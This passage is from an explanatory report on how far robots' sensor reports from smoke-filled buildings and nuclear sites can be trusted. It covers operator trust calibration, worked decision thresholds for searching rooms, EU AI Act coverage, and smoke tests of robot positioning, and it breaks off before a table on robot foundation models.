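# Reliability of Robot Data Analysis in Hazardous Environments, and What Users Need to See to Trust It

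## What robots report from dangerous places and what it means to trust them

Robots inspect places that people cannot safely enter, such as damaged nuclear reactors, burning buildings, mines and collapsed structures. Some walk on four legs or drive on tracks, and others fly. They carry cameras and sensors for heat, distance or radiation. An operator supervises the robot from a safe distance and acts on its reports. A report is any reading, detection, position, map or recommended action that the robot gives its user. Smoke, dust, darkness, heat, radiation, water, rubble and communication faults, collectively called degraded conditions, can all corrupt the data behind a report.

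Work on nuclear sites often starts with a robot survey, from the ground or the air, to map radiation hot spots, according to Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK's most radioactive places*. Nick Sykes, who directs a British research centre for robotics in extreme environments, says that when a radiation alarm sounds, a robot can also enter the room and find out whether something has leaked or a sensor has merely failed. The Los Angeles City Fire Department values its robots most for keeping crews out of exposures they might not survive, as Richard Diede explains in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026).

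### One report, from sensor to decision

A finding from Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011, shows how much interpretation can separate a robot's sensor data from a decision. In March 2026 the plant's owner, TEPCO, flew very small drones on 21 flights to film the underside of the Unit 3 reactor vessel. Analysts turned the video into a three-dimensional reconstruction, and in August the company announced an oval hole up to about 3 metres across, as Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026) reported. That size is calculated from the footage, and no one has measured the hole directly. TEPCO's head of decommissioning thinks it likely that molten fuel burned through the 14-centimetre steel, but this has not been confirmed, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). The company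 already plans to remove debris through the opening. Conclusions about the hole's existence, size, cause and usefulness all depend on the same footage, and each requires more inference than the one before.

In an invented example, a robot searches the rooms of a smoke-filled industrial building. It carries a thermal camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. For each room, it reports "person" or "no person", along with a confidence estimate of how likely the report is to be right. An operator outside reads the reports and decides where to send a fire crew. The robot can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a report of "person" for an empty room, and a miss is a report of "no person" for an occupied one.

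| Link in the chain | What happens in the room search | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | The thermal camera records heat | Hot smoke hides the body behind it |
| Estimate | Software computes temperatures, distances and the robot's location | Odometry, the robot's running estimate of its own movement and position, drifts by one room |
| Interpretation | Software classifies a warm shape | A warm motor of human size passes for a person |
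| Recommended action | Software ranks the rooms for the crew to enter | The ranking leaves out a blocked staircase |
| Display | A floor plan colours each room | Unsearched rooms have the same colour as empty ones |
| Human decision | The operator sends a crew or holds it back | The operator misreads a room number during a radio call |

Later steps in the analysis often cannot correct an early error. If the odometry drifts, the crew may enter the wrong room even when the thermal image and the classification are both correct. A flawed estimate is also easy to mistake for a measurement, as with the radiation dose rates that TEPCO published for Fukushima's Unit 2 in 2017 and later lowered. Ionising radiation can degrade the sensor images a robot navigates by and flip bits in its memory. The effect depends on the dose. Dave Megson-Smith of the University of Bristol told Ingenia that robots had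 shown no deterioration in signal in places where a person would not want to spend ten minutes.

The data structures that robots use make the display error in the table easy to commit. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulates search-and-rescue robots that each store their picture of the site as a grid of cells. Before the first scan, every cell holds a zero for "victim", which is also the value a cell receives when a scan finds nobody. Only the separate layers for exploration and confidence distinguish the two cases. A screen that showed only the victim layer would make an unsearched building look empty.

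A research institute in Suzhou, China, has built a robot much like the one in the example. It has four legs, a fire suit, a thermal camera for finding casualties and a laser camera that works through thick smoke. Software processes the data and sends the images to operators outside, according to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили чотириногого робота в костюмі пожежника, який витримує до 1000°C* (2026). The robot spent ten minutes in open flames, and *Fire-suited robot dog withstood 1,832 Fahrenheit blaze in tests* (Tyson, 2026) adds that its battery never got warmer than 110°F (43°C). These results are about whether the hardware survives, and a robot that survives a fire can still report the wrong rooms.

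### Accuracy, confidence and trust

People who ask whether a robot is reliable may be asking whether its report is accurate, whether its confidence estimate is right, or whether the user's trust fits both.

Suppose the robot marks 20 rooms "person", each with 90% confidence, and crews enter all of them. If they find somebody in 18, the confidence matched the results, and engineers call it calibrated. If they find somebody in only 12, the reports were 60% accurate and the confidence was 30 points too high. If the robot had given those same reports 60% confidence, the confidence would have been right, but the crews would still have entered eight empty rooms. A better confidence estimate therefore doesn't make the reports more accurate, but it gives the operator a reason to check them.

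Whether the operator uses that reason depends on trust. Over-reliance means acting on a report when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a report when it is right. Both definitions depend on the outcome, so an operator who sends a crew on a 60% chance of finding somebody alive may be making the best decision available and still be over-relying if the room is empty. Judging an operator from a tally of such cases therefore also requires knowing the stakes and the odds.

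Several recent papers distinguish people's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, treat trust as something in the person, shaped by experience and context, and trustworthiness as a property of the system in a given context. They also want designers to check confidence estimates against observed accuracy. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who trusts a robot the right amount, but only because it looks sturdy, would not meet that condition and would presumably keep trusting the robot after its camera failed.

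The same paper points out that studies measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow a system's predictions, even though the two concepts are different. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, object to judging calibration from overall trust ratings without objective evidence of performance. A high questionnaire score could reflect over-trust or a fair assessment, and researchers can tell which only by checking the robot's record.

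### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The standard account of well-placed trust is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always follow from trust, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. The review gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

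Lee and See judge trust by three properties, one of which is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability for the task and conditions at hand.

Resolution is the degree to which trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a robot is right in 95% of clear rooms and 65% of smoky ones, and the building has equal numbers of each, so 80% of the robot's reports are right. An operator who gives every report an 80% chance of being right is correct on average but 15 points too sceptical in clear rooms and 15 points too trusting in smoky ones. People seem to differ a good deal in resolution. In studies that Lee and See cite, some participants' trust closely followed changes in the system's capability, while other participants' trust hardly changed.

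Specificity means trusting the robot only for the functions it performs well, and only while it performs them well. If a robot detects people well but locates them badly, the operator should believe its report of a person but doubt the room number. Performance can also change during a mission, since a camera that worked on the ground floor may be useless two floors up.

Users don't need to be suspicious by nature to do any of this. Lee and See report an experiment with automation of constant reliability. People who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

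It can be hard to tell whether people rely on a robot too little or have good reason to avoid it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a military robot that the United States deployed in Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. The soldiers had evidence for their distrust, but whether they distrusted the robot too much depends on how often it malfunctioned, which the account does not give.

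*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as the tendency to defer to a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong report or to overlook a problem because the system did not report it.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case of over-reliance. The researchers filled a building with artificial smoke, set off fire alarms and let a robot offer guidance. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot guide people badly minutes before. The participants were evacuees accompanied by the robot, not operators reading its reports from outside, so the result is better evidence of how far over-reliance can go than of how common it is among trained operators.

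### What hazardous places change

In most workplaces, a person who doubts a machine can go and look, but nobody has entered the inner vessel of the Joint European Torus, a fusion research machine in Oxfordshire, for over 30 years, according to Ingenia. Distance also removes cues that people use without thinking. Remote operators of ships lose what sailors call "ship sense", which includes the feel of the vessel's motion and the view outside, according to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). The operator of a robot in a burning building cannot feel the heat or the floor, and knows the room only through the sensors whose reliability is in doubt.

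For the same reason, operators often cannot check a robot's report against the truth. If the robot reports "no person" and the roof then falls in, the operator may not learn for days whether the report was right. People ordinarily learn how far to trust a system by watching it succeed and fail, which is harder under these conditions. When Hancock and colleagues pooled the available studies, trust was more strongly associated with the robot's performance than with its other attributes, with an average correlation of 0.34. This correlation is moderate, comes from few studies, and would account for only about 12% of the variation in trust. Still, it suggests that people respond to a robot's performance when they can see it, which they often cannot do in a hazardous place.

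If a robot fails to detect a person, that person may be left to die, but a false alarm can also kill by sending rescuers into danger. In December 1999, a fire broke out in a vacant six-floor cold-storage warehouse in Massachusetts. Thirteen minutes after the first report of smoke, the incident commander heard that two homeless people might be inside. NIOSH's *Six Career Fire Fighters Killed in Cold-Storage and Warehouse Building Fire* (2000), the official American investigation, presumes that they had already left. Crews went in to look for them and to see how far the fire had spread. Two firefighters got lost, four more got lost while searching for those two, and all six died. The mistaken information came from people and was only part of the reason for the search, but a robot's false report of a person would expose a crew to the same danger.

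Nuclear work is slower, and its errors can go unnoticed for longer. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), TEPCO began surveying Fukushima's Unit 2 with a robotic arm in October 2026, expects the survey to take about half a year, and will use the images and 3D data to design new equipment. A wrong dimension might be noticed only when the finished equipment does not fit.

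Conditions also change during the mission. The smoke in the warehouse was light to moderate at first, so the search crews did not use ropes. Then heavy black smoke suddenly filled the second floor, and the crews there lost sight of one another. A robot's report likewise becomes less reliable as conditions change, because "no person" describes the room only at the moment of the scan.

The simulated robots of Dimša and colleagues keep a confidence score for the stored value of each cell. When a robot observes a cell, its confidence rises by a fraction of the distance remaining to 1. When the cell is out of view, the stored value stays the same, but the confidence falls by a fixed amount per step until it reaches zero. With a fraction of one half and a loss of 0.05 per step, two scans raise the confidence from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and it returns to zero after 15 steps out of view. This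 keeps old information from being mistaken for new. The score is a heuristic for quality and freshness, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such cells are still as the robot last saw them.

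## Stating what the robot must get right, and under what conditions

The claim that a robot "works in smoke" can be tested only if it specifies which of the robot's reports must be right, how wrong they may be, how thick the smoke is and what people will use the reports for. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act through physical machines, argues that any claim of trustworthiness holds only for a particular system configuration, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence. After a material change, such as a new camera, engineers cannot assume that the old evidence still applies.

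### Writing the requirement

For the invented room-search robot, a requirement might read:

> In rooms up to 8 metres long, with visibility of at least 4 metres, air below 60°C and data less than 5 seconds old, the robot shall report "person" for at least 70% of occupied rooms and at most 20% of empty ones. The incident commander will hold crews back from rooms with a "no person" report.

The requirements should state separate error limits for misses and false alarms, because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. In a building where 10 of 200 rooms are occupied, a robot that reported "no person" every time would be 95% accurate but find nobody. The requirements should also define the operating conditions in terms that people can measure both in a test and on site, such as "visibility of at least 4 metres" rather than "moderate smoke". Outside those conditions, the robot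 should report "not assessed" instead of "no person".

The acceptable error in a numerical reading may depend on whether the reading is too high or too low. Suppose a work plan allows each person a radiation dose of 2 millisieverts, and the robot measures 10 millisieverts per hour, so each person can stay for 12 minutes. If the true rate is 15, the person receives 3 millisieverts, 50% more than planned. If the true rate is 7, the job only takes more shifts than necessary. A site owner might therefore accept readings that are 40% too high but only 10% too low.

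Some of a robot's reports do not need such care. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Supporting the Implementation of Robotics and Remote Systems in the Nuclear Back-End* (2025), which deals with decommissioning and waste, suggests borrowing functional hazard analysis from the aerospace and car industries. Engineers list the ways each function can fail, then work out how each failure would affect safety. Applied to a robot's reports, this method would distinguish the safety effects of a wrong dose rate from those of a wrong battery level.

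The conditions can be the hardest part to write. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025) reports that drawings and records at old nuclear sites are often incomplete or out of date, and cites studies suggesting that uncertainty about the work in a sealed cell can reach 300%. Teams therefore survey the area first, possibly with a robot, and use the resulting map to specify the working robot. A survey robot's engineers have to write its requirements without that map. They can at least require it to record visibility, temperature and dose rate with every reading, so that users can later tell which readings came from conditions nobody had planned for.

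### How hazards corrupt the data

Many robots have failed at nuclear sites because of conditions such as extreme temperatures, dust, radiation and vibration, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status, Barriers and Cost-Benefits of Robotic and Remote Systems Applications* (2023). A failure is obvious if the robot stops, but harder to catch if it keeps sending plausible reports based on corrupted data.

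| Hazard | Effect on the data | A wrong report that can follow | What the requirement should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and dust | Particles scatter lidar light and hide the features a camera needs | An obstacle in open air, or open space where there is a wall | Visibility and distance to the target |
| Radiation | Rays add specks to images, and the accumulated dose ages electronics | A false detection, or a dose rate that is too low | Dose rate and total dose |
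| Darkness and bare surfaces | The camera finds no edges or textures to follow | A position that drifts | Light level and length of featureless stretches |
| Water | It bends and absorbs light, and puddles reflect lidar pulses away | A crack of the wrong size, or a hole in a wet floor | Depth, cloudiness and standing water |
| Heat | Warm surroundings hide a warm body, and hot air distorts images | "No person" in an occupied room | Air and surface temperature |
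| Weak communication links | Messages arrive late, incomplete or heavily compressed | A correct position for where the robot used to be | Age of data and share of lost messages |

Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light to a surface and back. In smoke, some of the light bounces off particles and returns early, so the sensor records a surface in mid-air. Smoke also weakens the pulse, and the loss compounds with distance. If each metre of smoke removes 20% of the remaining light, a pulse that travels to a wall 5 metres away and back keeps about 11% of its strength, and about 1% if the wall is 10 metres away. The same scattering puts a grey haze over camera images. Thermal cameras use longer wavelengths that pass through many kinds of smoke, but hot smoke glows at those wavelengths and can hide what is behind it.

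Radiation has both temporary and lasting effects on a robot's camera. Gamma rays release electric charge in the pixels, which appears as white specks in the image. The number of specks depends on the dose rate and falls when the robot leaves the area. Accumulated dose darkens the lens glass and makes pixels leak current, and much of that damage remains. A robot that passes a short test in a strong radiation field may therefore still fail after a week in a weaker one.

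Radiation detectors can also give false readings where the field is strongest. After each count, a Geiger counter needs a short recovery time before it can register another. With a recovery time of 100 microseconds and 20,000 detectable particles arriving per second, a simple model predicts about 6,700 counts per second, a third of the true rate. Software can correct for this up to a point, so the requirement should state the highest dose rate at which the reading must be accurate.

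Camera odometry computes the robot's movement from how corners and textures shift between successive images. In the dark, a longer exposure blurs these features, and a more sensitive setting adds noise that hides them. Lidar supplies its own light, but in a long, uniform tunnel each scan looks like the one before, so the software may compute that a moving robot is standing still.

An accurate measurement can still mislead an operator if it arrives late. If a robot moves at half a metre per second and its data take 4 seconds to arrive, the robot is already 2 metres past the position on the operator's screen. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists delay and outdated position estimates among the faults that can make a reasonable action unsafe.

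Hazards can also occur together. A robot that copes with darkness using lidar and with smoke using a thermal camera may still lose its way in a dark, smoky corridor. Only trials can show how large its position error will be under a given combination of hazards, so the requirement should name the combinations that the site owner expects.

### How sure a commander must be to leave a room unsearched

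How much error is tolerable depends on the action being decided. Let p be the probability that a room holds a person. Let C_entry be the loss from sending a crew into an empty room, including the danger to the crew and the time spent, and let C_miss be the loss from leaving an occupied room unsearched. Correct decisions are assigned zero loss.

Searching is the wrong decision with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_entry. Holding back is wrong with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_miss. The commander should search when

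(1 − p) × C_entry < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_entry / (C_entry + C_miss)

If missing a person is 50 times as bad as a needless entry, the threshold for sending in a crew is a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, that someone is in the room. The figure of 50 is a judgement about lives and risks that the people responsible for the rescue have to make. The rule also assumes that a crew will find anyone who is in the room, which is optimistic in thick smoke.

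Now suppose that the building has 200 rooms and 10 are occupied. The robot's error rates are invented.

| | Clear air | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Share of occupied rooms reported as "person" | 90% | 60% |
| Share of empty rooms reported as "person" | 10% | 20% |
| "Person" reports | 28, of which 9 are right | 44, of which 6 are right |
| "No person" reports | 172, of which 1 is wrong | 156, of which 4 are wrong |
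| Chance that a "no person" room is occupied | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Even in clear air, only about a third of the "person" reports are correct. Empty rooms outnumber occupied ones by 19 to 1, so a 10% false-alarm rate produces 19 false alarms for every 9 correct detections. The commander should still act on these reports, because 32% is far above the 2% threshold.

Smoke changes the practical meaning of only the "no person" report. Before the robot goes in, each of the 200 rooms has a 5% chance of holding somebody, so the commander should search them all. In clear air, a "no person" report lowers that chance to 0.6%, and the crew can skip the 172 rooms with that report, but one person is missed. In smoke, the chance after a "no person" report is still 2.6%, so the commander should search those rooms too. The robot's reports then save no entries, though they can help the commander decide which rooms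 to search first.

If a needless entry counts as one penalty point and a miss as 50, searching every room totals 190 points. Following the robot totals 69 in clear air and 238 in smoke. An operator who trusts the robot equally in both conditions would therefore do worse in smoke than one who had no robot and searched every room.

Smoke also makes entry more dangerous, which is a reason to stay out. If a needless entry became five times as bad while the harm from a miss stayed the same, a miss would be only ten times as bad as a needless entry. The threshold would rise to about 9%, and the commander should then stay out of the "no person" rooms. The chance that someone is in a "no person" room also depends on how many people are in the building. If only 2 of the 200 rooms were occupied, that chance would be 0.5% for the same robot in the same smoke.

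The required 70% detection rate is derived from the threshold. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the robot reports "no person" for 152 of the 190 empty rooms. If it detects 70% of the occupied rooms, it also reports "no person" for the 3 it misses. That makes 3 misses in 155 reports, or 1.9%, just below the threshold. A commander who cannot accept missing three people out of ten considers a miss worse than 50 entries, and should raise both that figure and the required detection rate. Test results are also uncertain, so a robot that scores exactly 70% in a few trials has not shown that it meets the requirement.

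### What site owners and nuclear regulators ask for

Owners of nuclear sites mostly want to see that a robot has already worked somewhere else. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey, which had gathered 47 answers by the end of 2020, the barrier most respondents highlighted was reluctance to use first-of-a-kind technology. The agency describes a "race to second place", in which sites become more enthusiastic once another has gone first. Respondents also reported a lack of knowledge about performance, reliability and cost. The agency considers the sample too small to establish general trends, but the difficulty it describes is real, because few sites will go first without field data that only a first user can provide.

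In 2025 the Nuclear Energy Agency proposed a shared database that, because no two sites are alike, would compare robots by basic task, including mapping and measurement. It would grade robots by whether they have been demonstrated or used extensively. To judge a robot's reports, a site owner would also need its error rates and the conditions under which they were measured, since long use alone does not show how often the readings were right.

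The more a failure could harm nuclear safety, the more evidence regulators want. In the ten cases the agency's expert group studied, this tied approval closely to the particular application. The group suggests an approach already used for smart devices, which are instruments with built-in software. Engineers justify the device once, for a stated envelope of use, and can then focus on what differs in each new application. An envelope of this kind would set the conditions of use for a whole class of robots, as the range of conditions does in a single requirement.

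The group found no consensus on AI in standards or international guidance, and people in the field disagree on how AI differs from machine learning. It expects regulators and nuclear site staff to find the large software libraries behind autonomous robots impenetrable, even when the algorithms are fully explainable. Regulators would then have to judge such systems partly as black boxes, by their inputs and outputs. Rules in Britain and most other countries often still require an operator to be in complete control of a remote vehicle or tool, according to *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning*.

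The group's main advice is to rely less on the robot by surrounding it with other safeguards. When a robot arm planned its own laser cuts in a radioactive cell in Britain in 2017, the concrete walls were much stronger than the arm, and a person could switch the laser off. These safeguards work well against dangerous movements, but they don't protect against a wrong dose reading. The equivalent safeguard for a report would be a second, independent measurement or a plan that stays safe if the reading is wrong.

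### What European law requires, and of which robots

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general rules on many of these points for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. None of the three articles gives a number, so the site owner still has to decide whether 70% is enough.

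As of December 2026, these articles do not yet apply to any robot, and many robots will never be directly subject to them. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law that kept the articles' wording but stopped them from applying directly to machinery, which includes most robots. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers.

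Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that manufacturers should in principle not need a second assessment under the AI Act, but that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that the change leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until 2028. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, with no warning to explain the failure and no record to establish its cause. The operator of a search robot that missed somebody would face much the same lack of warning and records.

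The three articles will apply directly from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III. These include safety components of critical infrastructure, which the European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, gives as an example of high risk. A robot that checks leak alarms in a working power station might qualify, while one that maps a reactor during dismantling probably would not. The annex also covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, but it is unclear whether that includes software that ranks the rooms of a single building for a crew already on the scene.

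Some robots fall outside the act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those that exist solely for scientific research. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the rules apply, it may keep selling that model without meeting them until the design changes significantly, although the original act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

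Developers who want to comply early have few technical standards to follow. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The act itself defines a system's intended purpose to include the specific conditions of use that the supplier gives in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. If a supplier advertises a high-risk robot for use in thick smoke, the robot would therefore have to handle thick smoke.

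## Testing the robot under degraded conditions

Testing is the only way to find out whether a robot meets its requirement. Testers run the robot in the stated conditions and in somewhat worse ones, and compare its reports with the truth. They want to know how quickly errors grow as conditions worsen and at what point the reports stop being useful.

### Designing the test

Testers start with a baseline in clear conditions, then worsen one hazard in measured steps while keeping everything else the same. *RoboSnap* (2026) tested a robot arm this way. The researchers moved the object about 10 centimetres, switched off the room light or covered the table with a cloth, making only one change at a time so that they could attribute any drop in performance to it.

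For the invented room-search robot, testers might place a heated mannequin in each of 50 rooms and repeat the search at four levels of smoke:

| Visibility | Occupied rooms reported as "person" | Range of true rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79–96% |
| 8 metres | 43 of 50 (86%) | 74–93% |
| 4 metres | 39 of 50 (78%) | 65–87% |
| 2 metres | 18 of 50 (36%) | 24–50% |

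The robot hasn't yet passed the requirement of 70% detection at visibility of 4 metres or more, because its true detection rate in those conditions could be as low as 65%. Its average over all 200 searches is 72.5%, but that includes searches at lower visibility, which the requirement doesn't cover. The detection rate drops sharply somewhere between 4 and 2 metres, and a further series at 3 metres would narrow down where. Measuring false alarms would require a separate series in empty rooms.

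Testing hazards in combination takes many more runs than testing them one at a time. With four hazards at five levels each, counting the clear baseline as a level, changing one hazard at a time takes 17 conditions, while testing every combination takes 625. At 50 runs per condition, the totals are 850 and 31,250 runs. Testers therefore run only the combinations named in the requirement, such as smoke in the dark. Even modest designs require many runs. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) needed 1,500 physical trials to compare two control programs on five tasks in five visual conditions.

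Testers also need to check that the degraded conditions affect the sensor data. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, cut the light around a robot arm from about 520 lux to 45. Four control programs together had 19 successes in 40 runs, compared with 20 in the brighter light. But images from the front camera were only 3% darker and those from the wrist camera 19% darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the programs would handle dark images. Cowling recommends logging the camera settings and comparing the images with those used in training. In smoke, testers could likewise log how many lidar pulses return, as well as the visibility in the room.

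A sensor that a hazard doesn't affect can hide the hazard's effect on the robot's performance. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested changes in the position of an external camera. It blanked the wrist camera, which had not moved and could have guided the robot on its own. This is a good way to isolate a cause, but a test meant to predict performance on site should keep every sensor the robot will carry and expose them all to the hazard, such as smoke.

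The true values must come from a source that the hazard does not affect and the robot does not use. Before the smoke machine starts, surveyors can fix points along the route with a total station, an optical instrument that measures angles and distances. For detections, testers need a list of the occupied rooms, and whoever scores the reports should preferably not know how thick the smoke was. The reference's error must also be much smaller than the error the requirement allows, and its clock must agree with the robot's, or the time difference will look like a position error.

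### From simulation to the field

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors across thousands of controlled conditions, with exact true values | Whether real smoke and sensors behave like the simulated ones |
| Recorded data with added corruption | How different software handles the same degraded data | How the robot would have moved or adjusted its sensors in response |
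| Smoke tunnel | How real sensors behave among real particles | The effects of heat, soot, rubble and other layouts |
| Field trial | Whether the whole system works at a real site, including with hazards nobody planned | The exact severity, often the true values, and results at other sites |

Simulation is the cheapest way to find weak points, but its results depend on how accurately it models the world, and its scoring can be wrong. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), the simulator counted 5 of 200 scenes as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. A program that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched the recordings of all the remaining claimed successes.

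Testers can take the recorded data from a real drive and delete lidar points or add haze to the images. They can replay one drive at ten levels of severity and through several programs, so any difference in the output comes from the corruption or the software. But the robot in the recording cannot slow down or turn back when its data get worse. Testers also add the corruption after the camera has set its exposure, so an artificially darkened image may be much darker than one a camera would take in a dark room.

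Smoke tunnels expose sensors to real airborne particles, but many use theatrical fog, whose cool, fine droplets cannot reproduce the glow of hot smoke that blinds a thermal camera. A robot that finds mannequins in fog therefore still needs to be tested near a fire. Field trials come closest to a real mission, but as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, physical tests can cover only a limited range of scenarios for a limited time.

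### Three smoke tests of robot positioning

Three recent studies tested whether a robot can keep track of its position in smoke. All three combine lidar with radar and with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Radar uses longer waves that pass through smoke, and it also measures how fast objects approach or recede, but its returns are sparser and noisier than lidar's.

The studies measure error in different ways. Absolute error is the distance between the robot's estimated and true positions. Relative error compares the estimated movement over a short interval with the true movement. Researchers summarise many errors using either the mean or the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error. The root mean square gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 metres have a mean of 3 metres but a root mean square of 4.6 metres.

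In *AF-RLIO*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2025) drove a small wheeled robot through dense artificial smoke outdoors and measured its true path with high-precision GPS. With lidar and inertial sensors alone, the root-mean-square absolute error was 12.8 metres. Their system, which switches from lidar to radar when usable features make up less than 1% of the lidar points for some time, had an error of 0.55 metres. The relative errors were much closer, at 0.141 and 0.114 metres. A brief failure in the position estimate can cause this pattern. If the estimated heading jumps by 10 degrees and everything afterwards works perfectly, the estimated position will still be about 12 metres out after another 70 metres. An operator who needs to know which room the robot is in should therefore look at the absolute error.

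Most of the improvement came from adding radar. With radar and inertial sensors but no lidar, the error was 0.67 metres, 12 centimetres more than with switching. That difference, on one smoke dataset, is weak evidence that switching is better than using radar throughout. AF-RLIO can also use GPS to correct its position, but GPS is of no use in a mine. If a test uses GPS to measure the robot's true path, the test is independent only if the software receives no satellite data.

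In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) repeated one 26-metre L-shaped route in a Swedish tunnel, in clear air and then in light and dense smoke from a fog machine. Their system computes several position estimates, each leaving out one set of sensors, and discards those that disagree too much with the rest. In clear air its root-mean-square error was 2.17, presumably in metres, compared with 2.99 for a conventional method that merges all the data at once. A single forward-facing radar did better than both, with an error of 0.97, while six radars together had an error of 3.98, so adding sensors can evidently make a position estimate worse.

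In clear air, the reference was a position computed from lidar, even though lidar was also one of the system's inputs. Lidar couldn't serve as a reference in smoke, so the only reference there was a path measured by tape. The study compares the estimated paths with this measured path but gives no error figures for smoke. It is therefore good evidence that the system keeps producing a plausible path in dense smoke, but it doesn't show how accurate that path is.

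The most realistic test took place in underground coal-mine tunnels, where Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) drove a robot more than 270 metres for *FIRE-LIVWO*. The robot went first through smoke and later along a uniform corridor where lidar can barely register forward motion. They compared its estimated positions with 20 points surveyed by total station. Besides lidar, FIRE-LIVWO uses a camera and wheel sensors, and it computes a visibility score from each image. The score fell from 0.88 near the start to 0.02 in the densest smoke. When the score is 0.4 or below, the software gives the camera less weight and adds speed measurements from radar.

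The full FIRE-LIVWO system had an average error of 5.7 metres. The error rose to 15.4 metres without the wheel sensors, and to 24.0 metres without wheel sensors or radar. Two systems diverged in the smoke, meaning that their position estimates drifted too far from the true position to produce a full path. These were FAST-LIVO2, an existing program, and a version of FIRE-LIVWO with wheel sensors but no radar. Hu and colleagues attribute both failures to false image data, which entered the calculation because neither system checked the quality of its observations.

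That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The version with neither radar nor wheel sensors performed poorly but did not crash, and adding wheel sensors made it fail. Without repeat runs, we cannot know how much of this was chance.

Hu and colleagues mark the two failures with a cross and give no error for them. Leaving failed runs out of an average could make a system that crashes in thick smoke look better than one that finishes with a large error, so testers should report the failure rate separately. Even the best result, an error of 5.7 metres, could place a person in the wrong room of an ordinary building. None of the three studies reports position error at a series of measured smoke densities, so a site owner cannot tell from them at what visibility these systems would fail.

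### Robot foundation models under changed conditions

Robot foundation models are general-purpose models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Most tests of these models use an arm that moves objects on a table, and measure how many tasks the robot completes rather than whether it reports correctly. These tests are still relevant to inspection because they show how software trained on images behaves when the images change.

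*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and variants in simulation under seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of them completed. "Image noise" covers fog, several kinds of blur, and the distortion caused by textured glass.

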